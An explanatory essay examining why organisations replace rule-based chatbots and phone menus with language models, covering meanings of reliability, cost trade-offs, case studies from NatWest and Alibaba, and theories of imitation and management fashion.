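# Why organisations replace reliable rule-based systems with less reliable language models

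## Rule-based systems, language models and the meaning of reliability

A rule-based system is software that answers each input it recognises with a response people wrote in advance. Examples include telephone menus, web forms that branch on the user's answers, and the older chatbots of banks, airlines and public agencies. A language model (often called an LLM, for large language model) is a program trained on large amounts of text. It writes a new answer each time by predicting what comes next. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many organisations have replaced rule-based systems with language models. This seems odd at first, because the older systems gave the same answer to the same input every time, while language models can give different answers, some of them wrong.

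Whether organisations lose anything by replacing rule-based systems with language models depends on what "reliable" means, which in turn depends on how the two kinds of system work. The difference is clear in how each handles a customer who asks an airline, "Can I get a refund after travelling?"

### The question in a scripted chatbot

The simplest scripted chatbots search a message for a keyword, such as "refund", and display a stored paragraph. Commercial ones are usually a little more elaborate. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi et al., 2026) describes the standard parts. Developers list intents, which are goals a user might have, such as claiming a refund. For each intent, they write sample phrases and attach an action, either a stored reply or code that books or cancels something. If a necessary detail is missing, such as the travel date, the bot asks the customer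 a prewritten question.

When a message comes in, the software compares it with the sample phrases. Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, a documentation page for the chatbot-building tool Dialogflow, describes how hand-written grammar rules and a machine-learning classifier are both used to find a match. Each candidate intent gets a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software selects the highest-scoring one if its score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it uses a fallback. The stock fallback reply in Google Cloud's *Default intents* is "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?", and many companies offer a human at that point. So a "rule-based" chatbot often uses a small learned component to interpret messages, but the customer still receives text that a person wrote and could have checked.

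Suppose the airline's staff wrote the refund intent for cancelled bookings. The classifier may match the traveller's question to it and return a paragraph about cancelling before departure, which doesn't answer the question. Or the match may score too low, and the traveller has to rephrase. Even when the match is right, the stored paragraph may give last year's policy.

Customers also describe their situation instead of naming the task they need done. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024), who work at Rasa, a company that sells chatbot software, give a banking example in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*. The bot has one intent for replacing a card and another for blocking a card, but the customer writes "I lost my wallet", which names neither task. The paper also reports that a list of intents becomes hard to manage once it runs to several hundred.

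### The question in a language model

A company that wants a language model to answer from the company's policies usually uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the company's documents for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model then writes a reply from that input.

It composes that reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case of a customer-support system that has just received the words "refund order please". The model gives a raw score to each possible next step: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. A formula then turns the scores z into probabilities:

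p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

When T, the "temperature", is 1, the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The software picks one option at random according to these probabilities, so identical messages would lead to an order lookup about 64 times in 100 and to a refusal about twice. The software adds the chosen token to the input, and the model scores the options for the next one, repeating until the reply ends. Because each token affects the scores for later ones, a small early difference between two runs can make their replies diverge. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely option to 0.869, and raising T to 2 reduces it to 0.453. A real model chooses among tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens at each step, but the arithmetic is the same.

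A retrieval-augmented system can make errors at several points. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates cases where the search misses the right passage, cases where the passage drops out before the model receives its input, and cases where the model has the passage and still answers wrongly. Retrieving more passages made it more likely that the right one was included, but beyond a moderate number the answers got worse. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists errors the model makes when writing the answer, including fabricating content, misusing the source text, failing to abstain, and relying on what it learned in training instead of the supplied documents. Many companies refund customers after the event, and many web pages describe how, so a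 model making this last error can fluently describe a policy that this airline does not have.

*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) points out that eligibility under a legal rule depends on applying particular conditions to particular facts in a set order. A language model can reach the right result without doing this, and then there is no guarantee that its result for the next applicant will also be right.

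### Why zero randomness is not repeatability

Most providers have let developers remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. In theory, this makes the model deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output.

In practice, a model that runs on someone else's servers may not give the same reply to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, traced the cause. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

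The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A hosted service processes many customers' requests in batches, which vary in size with how busy the servers are, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one ranks higher, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

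Engineers can fix this by rewriting the arithmetic routines. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 of the model's replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the faster of two repeatable versions took 42 seconds to do a job that the standard software finished in 26. An organisation that runs its own model can accept the slower speed, but one that rents access has to take what the provider offers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warns in its developer documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, changing the temperature from its default returns an error, so that setting is no longer available. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), from November, still describes the batch effect as present in production systems.

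Full repeatability would also be of limited use, because it only covers identical inputs and customers rarely type identical sentences. A deterministic model could consistently answer "Can I get a refund after travelling?" correctly but get "I've flown already, can I have my money back?" wrong every time.

### Four properties in one word

"Reliable" can mean at least four things. Determinism means giving the same output every time for the same input. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Coverage is the share of requests that a system can handle. Consistency is the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task all succeed or all fail. A model that words its reply differently on each run but is always right is consistent without being deterministic.

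A system that is more accurate on the questions it answers can still help far fewer customers. In an invented example, a scripted bot recognises 60 of 100 questions and answers 57 of them correctly, while a language model attempts all 100 and answers 85 correctly. The bot is right on 95% of the questions it answers, against 85% for the model, and gives 3 wrong answers where the model gives 15. But the model helps 28 more customers. Which system is more reliable depends on how much worse the organisation judges a wrong answer to be than no answer.

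Errors also differ in how easily an organisation can repair them. A scripted bot with an outdated refund paragraph gives the same wrong answer every time, so staff can trace the complaints to one place and fix the problem with one edit. (Changing the bot's intents is riskier because, as Bocklisch and colleagues note, it can break matches that used to work.) A language model that is right 95 times in 100 and fails unpredictably on the other 5 has no such paragraph to edit. Its operators can rewrite the instructions or the source documents, but they then have to test again to find out what else changed. An accuracy score does not show which kind of error an organisation faces. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to fill this gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

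One widely used measure of reliability is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in a test of customer-service agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools as well as answering. A second model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent passes if the database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. Each task is run several times. If a task succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. An older, similarly named measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, which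 a customer who has received a wrong answer about a refund cannot do.

The probability that a model succeeds every time falls quickly as the number of attempts grows. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has a probability of 0.75³, or about 42%, of succeeding three times in a row. If eight travellers bring the same refund question to a model that answers it correctly 95% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all eight get a correct answer is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. There is therefore about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer.

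That figure holds only if every question carries the same risk of failure. Suppose the system always answers 95 kinds of question correctly and always fails on the other 5. Its accuracy and its pass^8 are then both 95%, because it gets the same result on all eight attempts. An average accuracy of 95% is compatible with any pass^8 between 0.66 and 0.95. A scripted bot given identical wording each time is at the top of that range. A language model can fall anywhere in it, so measuring its pass^8 requires repeated trials.

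### Replacing rules, adding to rules, replacing people

A company that announces "AI in customer service" may have done any of three quite different things.

It may have switched off the scripted bot and let a language model answer in its place. Here a model replaces rules.

It may instead have kept the rules and added a model to interpret requests, which is known as a hybrid system. In the design of Bocklisch and colleagues, the model turns the customer's message into a few short commands from a fixed list, such as "start the money-transfer procedure" or "set the amount to 55", and ordinary code carries them out. The traveller's question would become something like "start refund enquiry; already travelled: yes", and the airline's rule would determine the answer. A banking assistant built this way passed 95.8% of 71 test conversations, against 47.9% for one built on intents. However, these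 are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the developers had used the same conversations as a guide while building both assistants. The tests also varied customers' actions more than their wording.

Hybrids can still misinterpret what a user says. Chalkidis and colleagues built a prototype on Denmark's Covid-19 contact rules, in which the software converts "No way, it is my neighbor" into a "No" to the question of whether the citizen lives with the infected person. The rules engine cannot skip a step or reach a conclusion that the rules forbid, but it also cannot detect that a valid-looking "No" should have been a "Yes". The prototype therefore displays its interpretation beside each answer and lets the user correct it. Other hybrids divide the work differently. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), code fixes the whole sequence of work and the model reasons only inside set steps.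 Errors can also arise in a hybrid's output. Rasa's system has an optional feature in which a model rewords the stored replies to sound more natural, and its designers concede that the new wording may not keep the old meaning.

Programmers disagree about how far such containment can go. The blog post *But LLMs are not deterministic!* argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts by surrounding them with tests and checks, and can do so again. *I still care about the code* (2025), an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that adding enough scaffolding to make a model predictable may remove what made it valuable. Both are about writing software, where programmers can quickly check code by running it. A company can't check a model's answer about a refund this way unless it writes the refund rule in code, which makes the system a hybrid.

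Finally, the company may have had no significant bot and used the model to take over work from its staff. Human agents also make mistakes and vary from day to day, and they draw wages, so the motive for replacing them is easier to understand than the motive for replacing a reliable rule-based system.

The puzzle of why an organisation would give up reliability it already had and had paid for arises only when a model replaces rules. There are four competing explanations. The first is that organisations make a sound trade, accepting more errors in return for coverage and savings that are worth more to them. The second is that organisations imitate one another, each treating its rivals' adoption as evidence that adoption is wise. The third is that managers and engineers advance their careers more by launching an AI project than by maintaining a script that works, whatever the effect on the service.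 The fourth is that the pressure comes from vendors, who sell language models and decide which older products to keep supporting.

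## The view that the switch is a sound trade

On the first explanation, organisations switch because the wider coverage justifies the extra errors, so their choice is not puzzling. Whether it does justify them depends on how much the rules were costing and how much harm a wrong answer does.

### What rules cost

A rule-based system is reliable only in the cases its designers foresaw. Someone who knows the subject has to state every rule, and *Knowledge Acquisition, Representation & Manipulation in Decision Support Systems* (2017) describes this step as the bottleneck in building expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to individual cases. Specialists tend to be over-cautious and to use the same terms in different senses. The work takes a very long time, and the finished rules may still be incomplete or contradictory.

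Adding rules later causes more trouble because rules interact. Suppose an airline has a rule that its cheapest fares are never refundable, and a member of staff adds another that refunds anyone whose close relative has died. Both rules now apply to a bereaved passenger with one of the cheapest tickets, and whether the passenger gets a refund depends on which rule the software applies first. *Verification of confliction and unreachability in rule-based expert systems with model checking* (2014) lists such conflicts among the typical faults of growing rule sets, along with rules that can never take effect and rules that depend on each other in a circle. Deleting a rule can also interrupt the system's reasoning, according to *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026).

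Even good systems have these problems. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC used a rule-based program called XCON to configure each VAX computer it sold. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders at 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance.

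Recent prices for changing rule-based software come from the systems that American states use to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A 2025 federal law made Medicaid conditional on work for many adults, so the states had to change their rules. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* added up company estimates for five states and got at least $45.6 million. In Iowa, the contractor Accenture had estimated up to $7 million for a state plan to check work status, then estimated about $20.3 million for the federal law, which required further changes. Correcting mistakes can cost even more. KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* reports that fixes and updates can take years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

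However, the estimates come from the contractors who would do the work, and the federal government pays 90% of the development costs, which gives states less reason to bargain. The figures also don't show that a language model would be cheaper, since someone would still have to turn the new law into a test that treats every applicant alike.

The same caution applies to US government spending on IT, a larger number that supporters of modernisation could cite. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems, according to *Information Technology* (2025), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Some of the oldest systems use COBOL, a programming language that fewer and fewer people can work with. But the total covers all kinds of IT, and a language model has running costs too.

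### What a model costs to set up

The usual claim for language models is that they need little preparation. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tested this on the task of matching a customer's message to an intent. The study split a public collection of 150 intents into two halves, representing two different apps, and trained a conventional classifier on the first. The classifier correctly matched 96.8% of the first app's messages but none of the second's, because it could only produce labels it had learned. A language model, Claude Haiku, scored about 94% on both when given only the relevant list of intents. On the full collection, the language model also identified 85.6% of the requests that fitted no intent, compared with 58.1% for a trained classifier.

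The language model lost its advantage on a narrow, stable subject. On a set of air-travel queries with about 5,000 training examples, the trained classifier was right 95.9% of the time and the language model 84.1%, though some of that gap came from awkward compound labels that the model worded differently. The classifier also responded in 2.4 milliseconds, while the model typically took almost a second.

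Preparing a classifier may not take much work either. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which trained classifiers needed on average about 100 labelled examples to match prompted language models, although some yes-or-no tasks took thousands. Both papers compare language models with trained classifiers, so they don't measure the saving over hand-written rules. They also cover only interpreting messages, and a company still has to supply correct answers. Organisations probably save the most on set-up when their customers ask about many things that keep changing.

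### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that an organisation receives 1,000 enquiries and that each one it passes to staff costs $6. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries answered | 400 | 750 |
| Share of answers wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 37.5 |
| Enquiries passed to staff | 600 | 250 |
| Staff cost | $3,600 | $1,500 |

The switch saves $2,100 and adds 33.5 wrong answers. Dividing one by the other gives $62.69, so the switch pays if a wrong answer costs the organisation less than about $63. In general, if staff cost c per enquiry, the rules answer R enquiries with error rate r, and the model answers M with error rate m, the break-even cost of an error is:

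h = c(M − R) / (mM − rR)

The result depends heavily on the model's error rate. The break-even cost rises to about $114 if the rate is 3% and falls to about $30 if it is 10%. The table also leaves out staff errors. If staff got 2% of their enquiries wrong, the switch would remove 7 staff errors, and the break-even cost would be about $79.

The calculation so far assumes that the organisation pays for all the harm its errors cause. In practice customers often bear part of it, for example by missing a deadline or giving up on money they were owed. If the organisation bears only a fifth of the harm, it gains from the switch as long as the total harm per error is below about $313. At $200 per error, the extra errors do $6,700 of damage, of which the organisation bears $1,340 and its customers $5,360. The switch is then rational for the organisation, which comes out $760 ahead, but a bad trade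 overall, because the organisation and its customers together are $4,600 worse off.

The calculation also counts against the sound-trade view, because the whole $2,100 saving comes from the 350 enquiries that staff used to handle. The model saves no staff time on the 400 that the rules already answered, and if its 5% error rate applies evenly, it gets 20 of them wrong, compared with 4 under the rules. If the organisation kept the rules for those 400 and used the model only for the rest, it would still save $2,100 but add only 17.5 errors, which would raise the break-even cost per added error to $120.

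Scrapping the rules makes sense only if their upkeep costs more than the 16 errors they prevent per 1,000 enquiries. At $50 per error, that is $800. An organisation with 6,200 rules, half of which change every year, might well spend more than that on upkeep, but one with a few dozen stable rules probably wouldn't.

### A bank's comparison with its phone menu

Sometimes the old system is not very accurate. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built for customers reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. The older system was a phone menu, which left callers to classify their own problems. The agent asks follow-up questions, assigns the case to a category and passes it to a specialist team.

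In a test with simulated customers, the agent's classifications were up to 30.6% more accurate than the legacy system's. The researchers took about 3,000 past cases and had language models play the callers, using the original phone transcripts, customer details and transaction records. When the bank's own experts tried out the agent, the improvement was 16.0%. People may be harder for the agent to understand than simulated customers, though the two tests may also have differed in other ways.

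The researchers, who work for NatWest, report only relative gains. A relative gain of 30.6% could raise accuracy from 50% to 65%, or from 70% to 91%, and the difference would matter greatly to customers. They say the agent has been deployed but give no accuracy figures from live use. Even so, the study supports the strongest form of the view. If the result holds up with real customers, the bank gave up no accuracy by replacing the menu, so there is no sacrifice to explain. The errors are also fairly easy to correct, since a specialist who receives the wrong case can pass it on, although the delay may matter to a fraud victim.

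### Falling prices and the value of starting early

Language models have become much cheaper to use. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, although the most expensive models showed no steady decline. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that one price index had dropped 54% since late May and another 48% since late February, partly because customers were moving to cheaper models.

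Lower token prices do not always make answers cheaper, because newer models often use more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. That cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but running the most capable models available at the time became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

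Tokens, though, were never the main expense in customer service. At $30 per million tokens, a conversation of 5,000 tokens costs 15 cents, compared with $6 of staff time. At $0.50 per million, it costs a quarter of a cent. Falling prices help mostly by making more accurate models affordable. Because tokens are a small part of the cost, the switch could also remain worthwhile if their price rose, which is possible. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that renting the chips that run the models became more expensive in 2026 while token prices fell, leaving sellers with costs above what they can charge.

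One argument for the switch is that models keep improving, while rules improve only when someone edits them. NatWest's agent gained 20.0% over the phone menu with Claude Sonnet 3 and 30.6% with GPT-5, so a bank with such an agent can get better results by changing the model. Early adopters also learn which questions the model gets wrong, which of their documents are out of date and when staff should take over. Even if the switch loses a little money today, that experience could be worth more later.

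Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, examines this argument with a mathematical model in which a firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying brings immediate income and experience, but it also commits the firm to a design that may capture only part of later progress. Let k be the firm's present ability to use AI, d the ability it would gain by deploying, ρ the share of future improvement that its installed system could absorb, and P the probability that adopting later will pay. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying now whenever:

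kP > ρ(k + d)

With invented values of k = 1, d = 0.2 and P = 0.8, faster progress favours waiting unless the installed system can absorb more than two-thirds of the improvement. A company that can easily replace one rented model with another may meet this condition, but one that has built its procedures around a particular model's quirks may not.

Running a pilot is better than waiting if the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Gaining experience is therefore a good reason to try a language model alongside the existing rules, but a weaker reason to switch the rules off. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, leaves competition out of the analysis, and fear of falling behind rivals could push firms to move sooner.

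### Counting the errors and who bears them

One objection is that an organisation can get whatever result it wants from this calculation by undercounting errors or leaving out the cost of finding them. In the illustration, having staff check all 750 of the model's answers at $2.80 each would cancel out the $2,100 saving.

In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) included such costs in a simulation of security operations centres, where analysts investigate warnings of possible cyberattacks. They counted the time analysts spend checking a model's output and redoing work it got wrong, and varied the uncertain inputs over many simulated runs. Most set-ups lost money. The profitable ones used highly accurate rented models, had low upfront costs and involved little uncertainty about how well the model would work. Letting the most accurate models work without human checks raised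 the amount an organisation could afford to invest from about 10% of its existing operating costs to 80–90%, so much of the financial gain depends on removing those checks. These results are simulated and concern work that people did before, so they do not show how often replacing rule-based systems is profitable.

Organisations may also judge accuracy from too little evidence. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested 72 combinations of task, model and instructions across six kinds of financial document work. In 57 of them, the system produced one completely correct run on one case, which is roughly what managers see in a demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy over repeated runs. Ahuja based that standard on professional experience, and firms might choose a different one.

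The number of answers staff had to check depended on the information that came with them. Without any indication of the model's confidence, staff had no basis for skipping any answers. When the answers included sources and a stated confidence, staff could skip about half and usually stay within a 1% error limit. In the illustration, that would leave about 366 answers to check, and there would be no saving if each check cost more than about $5.70. Adding a step in which the model reviewed its own work more than doubled the time taken, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

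Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, show how poor such a check can be. They use an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It caught only 7 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones. A check like this is worthwhile only if the benefit of avoiding 7 bad plans outweighs the burden of running 100 checks and losing one good plan. Samani and Atkeson advise adjusting how far a system relies on a model as evidence about its performance builds up.

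Even an accurate count of errors does not show who bears the consequences. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment in August 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace, covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled standardised problems, while the others dealt with every chat themselves. With the agent, chats were shorter on average, and customers were about as likely to come back with the same problem. But they gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat that the agent handled, so the company saved time by providing a service that customers liked less. However, the agent took over work from people who had been following scripted decision trees, not from other software.

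Organisations may be more tempted to leave errors uncounted as models get cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when automation costs little and checking requires scarce experts, organisations have an incentive to deploy systems unchecked and let hidden risks build up. Legal liability can shift some of the cost back to the organisation, as when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages for its chatbot's wrong advice.

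### What the view predicts

If the switch is a sound trade, organisations should be replacing rule-based systems where errors do little harm and keeping them where errors do serious harm. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, recommend a similar division, with general-purpose models for broad, low-risk tasks and specialised systems for high-stakes work in a particular field. They add that a simple chat window does not remove complexity, because the organisation still needs people to maintain and supervise the system behind it.

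The harm from errors here has to mean harm to the organisation, so the view also predicts more switching where customers have difficulty noticing errors, complaining or going elsewhere. Because the gain comes from answering questions the rules could not, organisations with a short list of stable questions should keep their rules, or at least keep them for those questions and add a model for the rest.

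Some of Alibaba's behaviour fits this view. The company gave its agent only standardised chats, which made up less than 10% of the total, and assigned a human supervisor to each one. It also ran a controlled experiment, as an organisation weighing advantages and disadvantages should. But it extended the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, despite the lower ratings. Perhaps managers had decided that the time saved mattered more to the company than the ratings, or perhaps they had made up their minds before seeing the results.

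## The view that organisations imitate one another

Alibaba's managers may have extended their AI agent to every worker for reasons that had little to do with the experiment's results. The second explanation is that organisations adopt language models largely because other organisations are doing so. They may copy others to look legitimate or modern, or because they treat others' choices as evidence. Researchers have studied each motive separately, and each leads organisations to behave differently once they see results.

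### Copying to look legitimate

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, try to explain why organisations in the same field become so alike. They call the process isomorphism and describe three forms. Coercive isomorphism occurs when governments or other powerful bodies push organisations towards the same practices. Normative isomorphism occurs when professionals with similar training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. Mimetic isomorphism is a response to uncertainty, in which managers who can't tell which technology works, or don't agree on what their organisation is trying to achieve, model it on others that seem successful. Investors, regulators and customers rarely question an organisation that looks like its peers, so copying can help an organisation even if it does nothing for the work itself.

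Customer service is uncertain in both its goals and its results. Managers may disagree about whether a chatbot is there to help customers or to keep them off the phone, and they may have no good measure of how often it is wrong. If a bank's rivals have all launched AI assistants, the bank may find it harder to justify having none than to justify having one that makes mistakes.

Some AI practices have spread as quickly as this theory predicts. According to IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026), 76% of surveyed organisations had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. But companies that are spending much more on AI may simply need someone to run it.

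Another weakness of isomorphism is that it explains why organisations converge on a standard better than it explains why the standard changes. When ChatGPT appeared, scripted chatbots and phone menus were already standard, so a bank that wanted to resemble other banks could have kept the ones it had.

### Copying to look modern

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) fills this gap by adding a second social expectation. People expect managers to be rational, using the most efficient means to important ends. They also expect managers to make progress, so managers must keep adopting new and better techniques. A management fashion is a short-lived shared belief that some technique is at the forefront of this progress. The belief has to be short-lived because managers would not seem to be making progress if the same technique stayed at the forefront for decades.

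Consultants, management gurus, business schools and the business press supply management fashions. They look for what managers are starting to want, choose techniques that might meet that demand, build a persuasive case for them and publicise it. Those who are slow to do this lose their standing as authorities.

Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their product. Articles about quality circles multiplied in the early 1980s, peaked in 1983 and had fallen back to their earlier level by 1986. By one estimate, 90% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, adopted them. A later survey indicated that more than 80% of the adopters had given them up by 1987. A 1999 follow-up with the same main title, Abrahamson and Fairchild's *Management Fashion*, found that writing about a fashion was emotional and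 enthusiastic while the fashion was rising and became more reasoned and qualified only as the fashion declined.

In this view, a rule-based system is at a disadvantage simply because it is old, however well it performs. A manager who replaces a ten-year-old phone menu with a language model shows the board a sign of progress that keeping the menu accurate would not, whether or not callers get better answers.

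In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, Abrahamson (1991) argued that the processes that spread efficient innovations may operate alongside others that spread inefficient ones. Fashionable techniques can still be good ones, so showing that language models are in fashion doesn't settle whether they are worth adopting.

### Copying as a way of inferring what works

Copying can also lead to bad choices when nobody cares about appearances. Two 1992 papers showed how, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. The second paper introduced the term "information cascade" for a run of identical choices in which later choosers ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them.

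Suppose firms decide one after another whether to replace their rules with a language model. The switch is either right for all firms or wrong for all, and at the outset the two are equally likely. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It can see what earlier firms chose, but not what their trials found or how the choice turned out. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it flips a coin.

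Firm 1 does what its trial recommends. Firm 2 can work out from this what firm 1's trial found. If its own trial agrees, it makes the same choice, and if not, the two trials cancel out and it flips a coin. After two firms, the probabilities are:

- both have chosen rightly: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
- both have chosen wrongly: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
- they have chosen differently: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21

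Suppose that firms 1 and 2 both switched, but firm 3's trial favours keeping the rules. If switching is right, the probability of this sequence is 0.595 × 0.3 = 0.1785. If switching is wrong, it is 0.195 × 0.7 = 0.1365. The chance that switching is right is therefore 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%, so firm 3 switches against its own evidence. Firm 4 learns nothing from this choice, because it knows firm 3 would have switched whatever its trial showed. Firm 4 is therefore in the same position as firm 3 and also switches whatever its own trial shows. The same is true of every later firm, so a hundred firms may switch because of the results of one or two trials.

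If the first two firms choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the next two. The share of sequences that end in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about a quarter. Firms that shared their trial results would be wrong much less often, since the majority result of 25 such trials is wrong less than 2% of the time.

The most important assumption is that firms see one another's choices but not the results. If, after two firms have switched, someone publishes an unfavourable result that is as informative as one private trial, the next firm will go back to following its own trial and the cascade will end. The risk of a wrong cascade also depends on how accurate the trials are. If each is right 90% of the time, only about 6% of sequences end in a wrong cascade. The model also leaves out differences between firms, although the switch can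 be right for one and wrong for another.

The main assumption only partly holds for companies adopting language models. Anyone can question a rival's chatbot, but outsiders can't see how many customers it misled or what the errors cost. Even NatWest's researchers published only relative gains for its fraud agent. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms deciding whether to buy AI services, but they built cascade pressure into the firms' behaviour, so the simulation can't show that real firms behave this way.

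### Reputation, pay and performance in earlier waves

The most detailed evidence that following fashion brings rewards comes from earlier technologies. Ping Wang's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (2010) summarises *Chasing the Hottest IT*, a study published the same year. The study followed 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All had appeared in *Fortune*'s ranking of America's most admired companies and had reported their technology budgets in an annual survey.

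Wang studied eight technologies and business methods that had been fashionable for a time, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship management software. Wang measured a company's association with each one by counting the articles that mentioned both while the technology or method was gaining popularity. A company could score highly without buying anything, so the study could separate being linked with a technology from investing in it.

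| | 1% more press mentions alongside a fashionable technology | Each $1 million invested in one |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation score, next year | 0.52% higher | 0.66 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Chief executive's salary and bonus, next year | about 0.27% higher | about $45,000 higher |
| Company performance | no difference | lower the next year, higher by the third year |

The gains in pay did not depend on the company's performance, measured as the sum of its returns on assets, equity and sales. Technologies past their peak in the press brought no gain in reputation, which suggests that the public was rewarding companies for novelty and not just for spending on technology.

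These are correlations, and in some cases cause and effect may be reversed. For example, journalists writing about a new technology may choose companies whose reputation is already rising. The investment figure for reputation also can't hold for large sums, because $10 million would then move a company 6.6 points on a scale with only nine points between top and bottom.

Even so, the study provides the most important evidence for the imitation view, which is that companies are rewarded for adopting a technology before it benefits the business, and whether or not it ever does. But the third-year gains are evidence against the idea that fashionable technology has no practical value. Wang notes that most of the eight technologies became a normal part of companies' work, whereas many companies dropped fashionable management techniques such as quality circles. The gains may not carry over to language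 models, because much of the software in Wang's study did what its rules specified, so companies that bought it did not have to accept unpredictable answers.

### What chief executives say about falling behind

For language models, the most quoted evidence comes from surveys of chief executives. IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and 24 industries, conducted between February and April 2025. In it, 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in "some technologies" before they clearly understand the value. That question was about technologies in general, although the survey was largely about AI. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology. The executives said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return.

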